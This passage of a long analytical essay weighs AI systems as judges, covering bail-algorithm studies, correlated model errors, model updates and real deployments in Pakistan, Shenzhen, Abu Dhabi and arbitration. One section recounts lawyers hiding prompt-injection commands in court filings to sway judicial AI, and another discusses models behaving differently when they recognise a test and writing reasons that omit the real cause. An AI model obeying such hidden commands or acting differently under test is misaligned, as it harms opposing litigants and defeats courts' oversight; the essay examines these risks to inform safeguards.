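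| Ben-Michael and colleagues | Public Safety Assessment, Llama 3 | Algorithm's own recommendations against the judge's decisions | Algorithms ordered more needless cash bail |

The first two studies held the release rate constant, so they tested how well an algorithm *ranks* defendants by risk. The Dane County analysis tested the actual recommendations, including the threshold for ordering cash bail. The judge ordered cash bail in 25% of cases when he or she didn't see the score, while following the score would have meant ordering it in 36%. If a quarter of all defendants would have been arrested again on a signature bond, a system that orders cash bail for 36% must do so needlessly for at least 11% of all defendants, even if it ranks everyone perfectly.

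The needless bail fairly counts against the recommendations, because a court that used them unchanged would order all of it. But the court could also raise the threshold for cash bail, so the Dane County results are better evidence against the recommendations than against the underlying ranking. A fairer test of a newer language model would give it the whole file, let it reason before deciding, and set its threshold so that it ordered cash bail as often as the judge did.

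The algorithms and courts differed too. Kleinberg's algorithm learned from a very large number of local cases, and officials in the mid-Atlantic city developed their score with local data and updated it several times. That simple score predicted misconduct almost as well as an algorithm like Kleinberg's, so complexity may matter less than local data. Judges' skill also varies from place to place. A score that does better than most judges in one city could do worse than a county's judges if those judges resemble the city's best 10%.

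The studies' main outcomes also differed. Kleinberg's was missed hearings, while Angelova's combined missed hearings with new arrests. Different errors also harm different people. D'Amour notes that a bad loan mainly hurts the lender, while a wrong refusal mainly hurts the applicant. In bail decisions, new crimes harm their victims, while needless jail harms defendants.

### Objections to the measures

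Some defendants who miss a hearing have fled, but others lost a letter, couldn't get time off work or had a sick child. An algorithm trained to predict missed hearings may recommend jail for disorganised people who would have come to court after a reminder. A judge who recognises and releases these people will score worse than the algorithm on missed hearings, even if the judge is better at predicting flight.

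Arrests are an unreliable measure of crime because the police miss many crimes and sometimes arrest innocent people. Suppose 20% of defendants from each of two neighbourhoods commit a new crime. The police catch half the offenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other, so the arrest rates are 10% and 5%. An algorithm that learns from arrests will treat people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky. Testing it against later arrests will appear to confirm this difference, and a judge who correctly treats both groups as equally risky will seem less accurate.

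Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in measures such as missed hearings than in arrests, which depend more on how many police officers an area has. Missed hearings are therefore easier to count consistently, but that doesn't make them a better measure of flight. A study that finds the same result with both measures is more convincing than one that uses only arrests.

Neither measure shows whether cash bail would have helped. The Dane County analysis counts cash bail as correct if the defendant would have been arrested again after release on a signature bond. But some defendants would pay the bail, go home and commit the crime anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on what would happen under both options, but estimating both outcomes together would require stronger assumptions.

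Even perfect records wouldn't settle what counts as equal treatment. Suppose a risk score labels people in two groups as high-risk or low-risk, and that in each group 60% of those labelled high-risk would commit a new crime if released, as would 20% of those labelled low-risk. The label then means the same thing in both groups. If 40% of group A and 28% of group B would commit a new crime if released, the score must label half of group A and a fifth of group B high-risk. Among people who would not commit a new crime, it labels 33% of those in group A high-risk and 11% of those in group B.

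A score that makes mistakes generally can't satisfy both ideas of fairness when the groups' underlying rates differ. Human judges face the same conflict, though there are usually no numbers to reveal it. A court comparing judges with an algorithm would need to decide beforehand which kind of inequality matters more.

### What scores have changed in practice

Existing risk scores predict only moderately well. Researchers often measure this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who went on to misbehave had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the Public Safety Assessment and COMPAS. They add that such studies seldom discuss how the selection of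 cases could distort the results.

Their review concludes that giving judges these scores has had modest effects at most. An analysis that pooled 22 observational studies found somewhat less incarceration and reoffending where courts used such tools, but more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias. In laboratory experiments, people who received an algorithm's advice predicted better than people without it, but worse than the algorithm. A sentencing tool in Virginia affected judges less over time. This evidence gives little support to the fear that judges will simply follow a score, though a drafted judgment might influence them more than a score would.

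A modest average effect can include larger effects in close cases. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to the explicit recommendation, separately from the prediction behind it. A court that tests only a score's accuracy could therefore miss how the way it presents the score affects judges' decisions.

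Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare the research to the stages of drug testing. Checking whether a score predicts anything is like an early safety trial, comparing it with judges is like a medium-sized trial against existing treatment, and measuring its effect in court is like a large final trial. They think it is too early to say whether better algorithms would have larger effects, and say future research might use language models to read reports and other documents. Their review wasn't exhaustive, and most of the studies it covers are American. Judges made all the actual decisions in the New York, mid-Atlantic and Dane County studies, so the results for an algorithm deciding alone are estimates of what would have happened.

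## Failures that human judges do not share

An automated judge could match human judges on average accuracy and still be a worse choice, because some of its failures have no close equivalent in people. For example, a party can hide instructions to the automated judge in a document, and the supplier can replace the system overnight with a version the court has never tested. Measuring the error rate on a sample of ordinary cases may not reveal either problem.

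### Instructions hidden in court papers

A language model receives the court's instructions and the parties' documents as a single stream of text. Nothing in the model reliably makes it treat the documents only as material to assess, as the American lawyers Bush and Gray explain in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (2026). If a filing contains an instruction to the model, the model may follow it. Placing such an instruction in a document is called prompt injection. The writer can hide the instruction from people reading the page while keeping it readable to the model.

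In May 2026, a labour court in the Brazilian state of Pará found a hidden command in the opening claim of an employment dispute. The worker was claiming about R$842,500 for overtime, severance and other sums, according to an article published by OAB-MT, the bar association of the state of Mato Grosso. The court fined two lawyers 10% of the claim and referred them for discipline. It still upheld part of the claim because the employer had not responded, which also meant that there was no opponent to examine the document.

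The lawyers had aimed the command at Galileu, an AI tool the court used, according to OECD's *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará*. Galileu can sometimes detect such attempts. AI Incident Database's *Report 7314* (2026) reproduces a labour court's account of the tool detecting one and alerting the judge. OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* describes how a court in Bahia sanctioned another lawyer after Galileu detected a hidden command.

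By June, courts in São Paulo and Paraíba had encountered the problem too (Tavares, *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais*, 2026). In September, two justices of Brazil's Supreme Court voted to fine a lawyer R$3,242 for a hidden passage of more than 400 words that argued his case and suggested the result. He admitted hiding the passage and said his client hadn't known (Macia, *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, 2026). Days later, one of those justices fined a second lawyer R$5,000. That lawyer said he had only filed a document that a colleague had written (Pontes, *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*, 2026). By November, the Superior Court of Justice, another of the country's highest courts, had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings (Bonin, *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças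 processuais*, 2026).

A man representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit hid text in his motions telling any AI system that read them to agree with him. Someone at the court noticed the odd layout. In August 2026, Judge Walter Spader let the lawsuit continue but required the man to file on paper from then on. Bush and Gray think this was the first American decision to punish such an attempt against a court. The court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the command could not have worked, but the judge held that this did not excuse the man. He compared it to arranging for "an automated agent to communicate covertly with a juror", according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. When the journalists gave ChatGPT one of the motions and asked for a decision, it ruled against the man and, when asked, replied that it had noticed the command and ignored it. This result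 is encouraging, but it comes from a single test of a clumsy attempt.

These cases show that litigants try to manipulate courts' AI tools, but not how often they succeed, because courts only know about the attempts they catch. Suppose a court receives 100,000 filings a year and 200 contain hidden commands. Screening catches 180, and the model follows the commands in five of the other 20. Those five wrong decisions would barely change the court's overall error rate, but every one of them would favour a party whose side had cheated. An accuracy test on ordinary files would miss the problem because none of the files would contain a command, and a test using known tricks would not show how the system would respond to new ones.

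Human judges face bribery and secret approaches, but a judge who reads a sentence ordering her to allow a claim will recognise it as improper. Brazilian guidance on hidden prompts relies on judges to do so. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), written for judges in Minas Gerais, calls the judge's own conduct the most effective barrier. It tells judges never to let a tool weigh evidence or decide the merits, and to have people check everything it writes. An automated judge would remove that protection, and the court would have to rely on technical defences, such as comparing what a person sees on each page with the text the software extracts. CNJ's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026), from the council that oversees Brazil's courts, proposes measures for preventing, detecting and auditing hidden prompts.

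Fines may not deter enough people. Suppose a court catches half of all attempts to command the AI judge, fines each offender it catches 10% of the value of the claim, and still decides the claim on its merits. Leaving aside professional discipline, an attempt pays if an undetected command raises the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

### False and invented authorities

Text that everyone can see may also mislead a model, especially if it looks like law. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,127 four-option multiple-choice questions about how one EU law affects another, for instance by repealing it or extending its validity. The models answered first from memory, then with the relevant legal texts, and then with altered versions of those texts. The altered versions had different details, such as dates or the scope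 of an exception, that pointed to a wrong answer without stating it. The instructions allowed the models to disregard material that seemed misleading.

| Model | From memory | With genuine texts | With altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

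With altered texts, three of these four models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. On at least 56% of the questions, Gemini answered correctly without any documents but incorrectly with the altered texts. The models that made the best use of genuine texts were also the most easily misled by altered ones. A smaller model, GPT-OSS 20B, scored 88.4% with genuine texts but 35.7% when the researchers had altered only a fifth of the passages.

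Molfetta and colleagues didn't test human judges, so their results don't show that humans would do better. A lawyer who received a convincing forgery of a regulation and couldn't look up the original might well rely on it. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. They also conclude that current models can't tell whether a law is still in force, but their figures support this only for weaker models. With genuine texts, Gemini correctly answered 98.8% of the questions about implied repeals, compared with 62.1% for Llama.

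A court could reduce the danger by having the system take legislation only from an official database. The system could still be misled by false statements about what a real case decided. Human judges rely on the opposing party to challenge such statements, but in many small claims the other side has no lawyer, and some defendants never respond. Accuracy tests can miss this weakness because researchers usually supply the correct law along with the facts.

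A model can also invent a legal authority. It writes citations token by token, like any other text, so it can produce a plausible name and date for a case that does not exist. Courts were still dealing with the results in 2026, mainly in lawyers' filings. In May, a justice of Brazil's Superior Court of Justice criticised a petition that relied on non-existent decisions, but considered the request anyway because the case was serious, according to Correio da Manhã (2026). In June, the Connecticut Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer over invented citations. In August, a labour court in the Brazilian state of Sergipe fined a company whose lawyer had used AI and cited invented precedents, as Souto reports in *TRT multa empresa após advogada usar IA e inventar precedentes judiciais* (2026).

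These rulings can't be used to estimate how often current models invent citations, because courts don't count the filings in which AI cited real cases correctly. Rates for models from 2023 or 2024 can't be used for this either. In the *Commit or Abstain?* test described earlier, a recent model made the related mistake of choosing the wrong legal point for about a quarter of the citations. But the model had to answer from memory, whereas a court's system could look up the case.

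If each citation an AI judge writes has a 0.5% chance of being invented, about 5% of judgments with ten citations will include at least one invented case (1 − 0.995¹⁰). Human judges misread precedents, but they seldom make up a case. A test that scores only the result will count a judgment with the right result as correct even if its main authority doesn't exist. Software can look up every citation before the judgment is issued, so this failure is easier to catch than most, though it is harder to check that a real case supports the point it is cited for.

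### Rehearsing with the judge

If a court uses a model that anyone can buy access to, a lawyer can try out 20 versions of her argument on it before the hearing. She can't do that with a human judge, though she may learn the judge's preferences over the years. Tests on decided cases have shown that rewording alone can change a model's answer. If each new draft in a close case had an independent 10% chance of turning a defeat into a win, the chance that at least one of 20 drafts would win is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

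The true figure would probably be lower because real drafts resemble each other, and in a clear case perhaps no wording would work. But parties tend to fight over close cases. In the freelancer's dispute, the business might test hundreds of versions of its defence, while she submits the only version of her argument she has written. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) found that software litigants trained through repeated play won more simulated lawsuits than litigants following fixed rules, although the judge was only a simple set of probabilities.

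Files from past cases can't reveal this weakness, because the people who wrote them were writing for a human judge. A tester would have to pay people to search for winning phrasings and see how often they succeed without adding new facts or arguments. Keeping the exact model and instructions secret would make it harder to try out phrasings in advance, but also harder for the public and outside experts to examine the system. The court could also have the AI judge decide the case on several neutral paraphrases of each side's submissions and take the majority result, so that the outcome depends less on any one phrase.

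Rehearsal could also make a loss harder to accept. Spader warned that AI tools tend to be agreeable, so a litigant who asks only for support will get it, and may then see a ruling against her as illegitimate. A litigant whose own copy of the model predicted a win would have even more reason to feel cheated if the court's copy ruled against her.

### One mistake in thousands of cases

Suppose a court decides 10,000 claims a year and gets 5% of them wrong on average. If many human judges make these mistakes independently, the yearly total will usually be between about 455 and 545, and the mistakes will be spread over all kinds of litigants. A single model can have the same error rate because it misreads one rule, such as the rule on when a consumer may cancel a contract. All 500 mistakes would then affect consumers who had cancelled. In a random sample of 400 cases, a tester would expect to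 find about 20 errors whether the judges or the model decided them.

The difference matters most on appeal. Say 200 of the 500 wronged litigants appeal. A human judge who recognises the misreading 80% of the time will correct 160 of the decisions. If the same model decides the appeals and repeats the misreading, it will correct none.

Using a different company's model for appeals would help only if the two models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built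 them. As models improve, they may therefore share more of their remaining mistakes.

In a case that a court can only allow or dismiss, two wrong answers are always the same, so the important question is how often two models go wrong in the same case. If their error rates are p and q, and the correlation between their errors is r, then

both wrong = pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to 15 models that judged whether statements were true. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. These figures come from the models' internal activity, but errors in their written answers were about as closely correlated. The table below applies the correlations to the example of 10,000 claims, assuming that both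 models have a 5% error rate and that every loser appeals.

| Model hearing the appeals | First model's 500 errors that it repeats |
|---|---|
| Same model, same misreading | 500 |
| Another model from the same family | 196 |
| A model from a different family | 149 |
| A model with independent errors | 25 |

A second model would catch most of the errors in this example, but it would repeat about six times as many as an independent one would. In the actual data, switching families helped less. The share of false statements that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% under one method of reading the models, but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% under another. The accuracy of the individual models also mattered, so a more accurate model from the same family could be the better choice.

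Adding more models soon stops helping. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel of nine AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of models. Nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced almost no such items. Unanimity is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT and Claude models also shared some wrong answers that each had given with high confidence, although the sample of 46 questions was too small to be conclusive.

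None of these tests used court cases. Human judges also share mistakes, because they have similar training and follow the same precedents. If a supreme court misreads a statute, every lower court must repeat the error, and the same kind of litigant loses each time. But a precedent is public, so lawyers can criticise it and lawmakers can reverse it. A model's misreading may appear only in its separate decisions on thousands of small claims. Benefit agencies have made mass errors with much simpler software.

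To find such errors, a tester has to group cases by the rule that decides them, because random sampling is unreliable for rare rules. If a rule decides one case in 200, a random sample of 400 will contain about two such cases on average and has a 13% chance of containing none.

### Changes after the test

A test shows how well one version of a system performed with one set of instructions. The supplier may later release a new model, or the court may rewrite the instructions to address a complaint. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can also change it without asking the court, unless a contract prevents this.

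A newer model isn't always better at a particular task. In Posner and Saran's car accident experiment, GPT-4.1 followed the designated law far less often than the older GPT-4o. Yagubyan compared an older and a newer small OpenAI model as judges of pairs of answers, and the two models agreed on only 76% of the questions.

Average accuracy can hide this kind of change. Suppose the old version gets 60 of 1,000 test cases wrong. The new version corrects 50 of those but makes 40 new mistakes, so it gets 50 wrong. The error rate has fallen from 6% to 5%, yet 40 people who would have rightly won now lose. If most of them are tenants, the update has made the court worse for tenants.

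A tester can find the changed decisions by running both versions on the same stored files. Each version needs several runs per file, because some answers change between runs even when the model doesn't. In Yagubyan's data, a single run differed from the model's usual answer 13.6% of the time. On average, it took 11 runs for the majority answer to have a 95% chance of matching the result of 50 runs. This takes less work than a full comparison with human judges, but someone still has to decide which of the changed decisions are right.

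A court could refuse all updates by keeping its own copy of a downloadable model, but it would also keep the model's known flaws, including any weakness to newly discovered hidden commands. The law would also keep changing, and a model trained before parliament amends the rules on late payment may apply the old rules from memory unless its input includes the new text. If the model then follows whatever text it receives, it becomes more exposed to the false authorities that Molfetta and colleagues tested.

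A supplier can change how a court's AI judge decides all its cases by updating the model. Human judges also change as they learn, grow tired or sometimes misunderstand a new statute, but they don't all change on the same day, and no outside company can alter how every judge in a court decides. If the supplier updates its model every three months and a proper test takes six months, a court that accepts each update will never be using a system that has passed the test.

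### Behaviour that differs under test

Testing also assumes that a system will behave the same way in use. This assumption can fail if the model detects signs of a test, such as unusually tidy files or invented names, and responds differently.

The form of a test can change the result. In the mock-juror experiment, the bias against White defendants disappeared from the OpenAI models' answers when the models compared two transcripts side by side. A tester who used only the paired transcripts could have missed the bias, though its disappearance doesn't prove that the models recognised a test.

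Suppose a court finds that a model favours landlords, and the supplier provides a new version that shows no such bias on a set of invented cases. The new version may treat tenants fairly in general, or only when a file looks like a test. The court can't tell which from the improved score alone.

Still, a model has no obvious reason to decide a dispute over an unpaid invoice differently in a test. It seems more likely that a model that recognises a test question might reason more carefully or look for a trick, and then make more mistakes on messy real files. If it got 4% of test cases wrong and 7% of live ones, a larger test of the same kind would estimate the 4% more precisely but still miss the 7%. Asking the model how it would behave wouldn't settle the matter either, since its answer might not match what it does.

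People also behave differently when observed. A candidate for a judicial post may be more patient in a mock hearing than she will be ten years later, and the judges in the 1974 sentencing study knew that no one would serve the sentences they chose. But a judge keeps working in front of colleagues, lawyers and the public, who may notice if her behavior changes. The best safeguard for an automated judge is to test it on real incoming files, in exactly the form it would receive them in use, so that nothing marks them as a test.

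### Reasons that leave out the cause

A model's written reasons may omit what led to its decision. When the models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested contradicted themselves on the same question, a legal expert found no unsound analysis in the answers. If a model can write good reasons for either result, the reasons in one judgment can't fully explain why the model reached that result instead of the other.

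Training could also hide a cause of a model's decisions that its written reasons used to reveal. Suppose a developer notices that a model sometimes writes that a claimant seems unreliable because her English is poor, and trains it with a penalty for every such sentence. Afterward, a claimant's English might no longer affect the result, or the model might only stop mentioning it. The written judgments would look better in both cases, and a panel assessing how persuasive they are might give them higher marks.

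Human judges share much of this failure. In the war crimes experiment, none of them mentioned the defendant's character. Psychologists call it rationalisation when people give acceptable reasons for a choice they made on other grounds, often without realising it. An automated judge could be worse in one respect, because a single training error could make it omit the same cause from its reasons in every case. But it is much easier to check, because a tester can correct the claimant's English and run the file again. This finds only the influences that someone thinks to test for, and a model may respond to details that no human reader would suspect.

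## What courts and arbitrators using AI have recorded

Some courts and arbitrators already use AI in real disputes, and a few have published results. In nearly all of these systems a person signs the decision, so the results mostly measure how well people work with AI. Government agencies have gone further and let software make findings against people with no human decision. Two of those systems failed badly, and their large errors lasted a long time.

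### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

The largest experiment took place in Pakistan's trial courts. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built an assistant called JudgeGPT for these courts and randomly divided 1,559 trial judges, about half the country's total, into three groups.

| Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Average logins | Average prompts |
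|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,197 | Yes | How to use the tool in judicial work | 56 | 212 |
| 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general | 10 | 25 |
| 182 | No | Technology and law in general | 0 | 0 |

JudgeGPT combines a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family with a search engine covering 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes. When a judge asks a question, the software finds the ten most relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The answer cites these passages in footnotes that the judge can open and check, and the judge still makes the decision.

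Judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept, in nearly 60% of prompts to JudgeGPT. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already settled the point and wanted help with the text. In the remaining fifth, judges handed over more of the work, for example by asking which decision was right or requesting an opinion with little guidance. Whether JudgeGPT was effectively the judge in those instances depends on how carefully the judge checked its answer, which the chat logs can't show.

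The main result is that courts resolved more cases. In March 2024, Mehmood and colleagues assigned some judges to JudgeGPT and its training. Pakistan publishes its figures by district, so the researchers compared districts by the share of judges assigned. They estimate that a district with the median share, about 20%, resolved 1,848 more cases in 2024 than it would have if none of its judges had been assigned. That increase is 6.3% of the average district's total.

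This analysis doesn't compare the three groups directly, because the two smaller groups took their courses in early 2025, after the court records end. Judges also joined the trial voluntarily, so a district's share depended partly on how many of its judges had signed up. Districts where more judges signed up may already have been improving. The districts looked similar beforehand, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

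The effect is also surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole increase, each of them must have resolved about 32% more cases (6.3 divided by 0.2). Judges reported deciding 115 cases a month, so each would have resolved about 36 extra cases a month with a tool to which they sent a little over 20 prompts. The course may have improved their habits in other ways, or they may have used other AI tools. Even in the group without JudgeGPT, 55% of those who answered a later survey said they often used generative AI. The researchers used the same increase to estimate that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saved the courts about $38.50.

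Deciding more cases is no improvement if more of the decisions are wrong, so Mehmood and colleagues looked at appeals, which run at about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases. At median exposure the rate fell by roughly 0.2 per 1,000, which they call only suggestive. This is reasonable evidence that the trained judges didn't start issuing large numbers of plainly careless decisions. But the appeals counted here go to other judges within the district courts, and it will take years to see how many decisions the higher courts reverse.

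AI could also change how willing people are to appeal. Suppose 100 of 1,000 decisions are wrong and 10% of the people who wrongly lose appeal, making ten appeals. With AI, 120 decisions are wrong, but the judgments are better written, so only 8% of the people who wrongly lose appeal. The number of appeals falls to between nine and ten, even though the court makes more mistakes.

The other measure of quality was the judges' written opinions. Judges submitted opinions from before and after the trial as part of their course, and a newer model, GPT-5-mini, chose the better one in each pair without being told which was which. It chose the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and its training, and 42% for judges without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73%).

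Still, the analysis covered only 259 judges, who had picked the opinions themselves, and the difference could be due to chance. Neither the lawyers nor the model could tell from an opinion alone whether the judge had believed the right witness. Mehmood and colleagues say they did not study AI as a replacement for judges. Nobody had JudgeGPT decide a set of cases by itself, and its underlying model is now far out of date. The trial is better evidence that training increases use of the tool, since judges who had learned to use it sent it eight times as many prompts as those who only had access.

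### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit body that administers private arbitrations, gives AI a larger part in the decision. In November 2025 it launched an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes between two parties who want a decision based on documents alone. The association trained the system on its own past construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts, according to its announcement (AAA-ICDR, 2025).

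AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page describes a process in which a human arbitrator issues the award. Both parties must opt in. They submit their arguments and evidence, then confirm or correct the system's summary of their submissions. The arbitrator edits a summary of the key issues and comments on the system's analysis of each one. The system then drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises where necessary and signs.

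The parties can check the summaries, a useful safeguard that ordinary courts seldom offer. If the freelancer's case went through this process and the summary wrongly said that both sides accepted a May delivery date, she could correct it before anyone relied on it. But the parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award, so they can't catch a bad argument about what an email proves or tell how much of the final award the arbitrator wrote.

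The association reports early savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time, but doesn't say how many cases these figures cover or how it chose the cases for comparison. Parties who both agree to try a new procedure may have simpler disputes, or get on better, than those who don't. The association also says in its announcement that starting with a narrow type of case allowed it to test the system's accuracy, but neither the announcement nor the product page gives an accuracy rate. The savings don't show how accurate the system is, since it could save as much money while getting more awards wrong.

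Outsiders can't easily fill the gap, because arbitration awards are often confidential. Gorer (2026) warns in *AI Arbitration* that a system trained on an institution's own awards may reproduce its habits, such as consistently favouring certain contract clauses. If it were tested against other awards from the same institution, the system would then score well for repeating those habits. The association could publish how often its arbitrators change the result in the draft, but a low rate could mean either that the drafts are good or that the arbitrators aren't reading them closely.

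The association also offers a "Resolution Simulator", powered by the same system, which models how an arbitrator might analyse a claim before anyone files it. This could help people settle weak claims early. It also makes the danger of rehearsing with an AI judge less hypothetical, since a company could test its arguments on software related to the system that will later draft the award.

### Shenzhen and Abu Dhabi

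Courts in Shenzhen, a Chinese city of about 18 million people, have used AI on a much larger scale. Their system went live in June 2024 and had assisted in more than 600,000 cases by June 2026, according to *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (Yicai 第一财经, 2026), an interview with the Hong Kong law professor Liu Zhuang. By the end of August, it had assisted in more than 700,000 cases and helped to draft 678,000 documents, according to a white paper on the system summarised in *从辅助办案到数智原生* (Wu 吴, 2026).

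The system extracts facts from the file, identifies the disputed issues and suggests questions for the hearing. Its main function is to write the reasons for a judgment. Liu, who interviewed about 20 judges and developers, describes a fixed order in which the judge reaches a provisional decision, the model drafts reasons for it, and the judge edits the draft. China's Supreme People's Court forbids AI to replace a judge's decision. Because judges decide the cases, even 700,000 of them provide almost no evidence of how well the model would decide.

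The white paper reports that Shenzhen's judges closed an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before. The appeal rate fell by 48%, and the rate at which higher courts changed decisions or sent them back fell by 65%. The white paper partly attributes these changes to other reforms, including more specialised courts and better case management. No randomly chosen group of judges worked without the system, so nobody can separate its effect from that of the other reforms.

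A change in the mix of cases could also produce such a fall. Suppose a court decides 1,000 complex cases, of which 20% are appealed, and 1,000 simple ones, of which 2% are. The overall appeal rate is 11%. If the number of simple cases then rises to 4,000, the rate falls by about half, to 5.6%, even though no judge has improved. Reversals may also have fallen because Shenzhen's intermediate court, which hears appeals from the district courts, uses the same AI system. If the software overlooks an issue in a file for the first judge, it may overlook it again for the appeal judges.

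Liu also worries about what he calls an echo of bias, in which the model always provides tidy arguments for whatever the judge decided first. A judge who finds, while writing her reasons, that they don't hold together may change her mind, and software that can justify either result removes that check. Liu says there isn't yet enough evidence to know whether this happens. In September 2026 the system's functions were being tested in 23 courts across 11 provinces, with more to follow, according to *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026), a local news report by 第一现场.

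Abu Dhabi's platform works in the opposite order. In certain types of case, it recommends a decision and drafts the judgment, citing laws and earlier rulings, but the recommendation doesn't bind the judge. The first phase serves prosecutors and criminal courts, according to Al-Ittihad's (مركز الاتحاد للأخبار) *"قضاء أبوظبي" تبدأ التشغيل الفعلي للمرحلة الأولى من منصة الذكاء الاصطناعي القضائية* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi to launch world's first AI judicial platform in September 2026* (2026) reported that the emirate planned to start this phase in September 2026 and complete the rollout over 18 months. The first phase began on schedule.

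Because Abu Dhabi's system recommends a result, Abu Dhabi could compare each recommendation with the judge's decision, which Shenzhen can't do. But a judge who has already read the recommendation may just be following it, so the comparison would be much more informative if judges in a sample of cases recorded their own view before reading it. By early December the platform had been running for only about two months, which is too short to learn much from appeals.

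Abu Dhabi already issues some orders with no human involvement. The Law Reporters' *ADID Expands AI Integration to Automate Key Judicial procedures, Notary Services* gives the examples of lifting a travel ban or cancelling an arrest warrant once someone has paid a fine. These orders come closest to the work of an automated judge, but they usually depend on a single fact that can be checked in payment records. Success with them would be little evidence of how well AI would decide disputes in which the evidence conflicts.

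### Two automated systems that failed

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. When records didn't match, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If the claimant didn't give a satisfactory answer, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case. The agency then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. State reviews later found that most of these fraud findings were wrong.

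| How the agency made the finding | Fraud findings | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015, after almost two years, and didn't finish reviewing the old ones until 2017. People had objected from early on, but each saw only one case. The overall error rate became visible only when someone reviewed the files.

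The Australian government used its Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, to find people it had overpaid in benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in six months, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next six. Averaging makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she earned nothing. The government would treat her as having hidden income and ask her to prove otherwise, sometimes years later.

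The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021. Some of them may have been overpaid, but an average couldn't prove it. In the terms used earlier for jury verdicts, such a debt could be right on the omniscient view but wrong on the procedural one.

A Royal Commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had doubted the method's legality before the scheme started. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, correctly ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government didn't appeal or stop the scheme, and other people couldn't rely on the ruling because the tribunal didn't publish such decisions. The government kept using the method for more than two and a half years after the ruling, and abandoned it only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in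 the Federal Court.

Both programs followed simple rules, so they aren't evidence about how accurately a language model would decide cases. They were also used by an agency trying to recover money, whereas a court is supposed to be neutral. But they are good evidence that a right of appeal doesn't ensure that errors are found early. A court using an automated judge would need to check a sample of unchallenged decisions, and to look for the same error in other cases after even one successful appeal.

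### Whether a human signature is a safeguard

A signature makes someone responsible for a decision, but it reduces errors only if the person signing corrects wrong drafts more often than she makes correct ones wrong. In Michigan, the error rate was 44% with some human involvement and 85% without it, which suggests that the involvement helped. But officials may have handled different kinds of cases from those the software decided alone, and wrongly accusing people of fraud 44% of the time is too high an error rate for human involvement to count as an adequate safeguard.

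The published results from Pakistan, Shenzhen and the AAA don't include the share of wrong drafts that judges or arbitrators caught. Experiments on how often people catch AI errors have mostly tested other professionals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly, and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for the least experienced and 46% for the most experienced.

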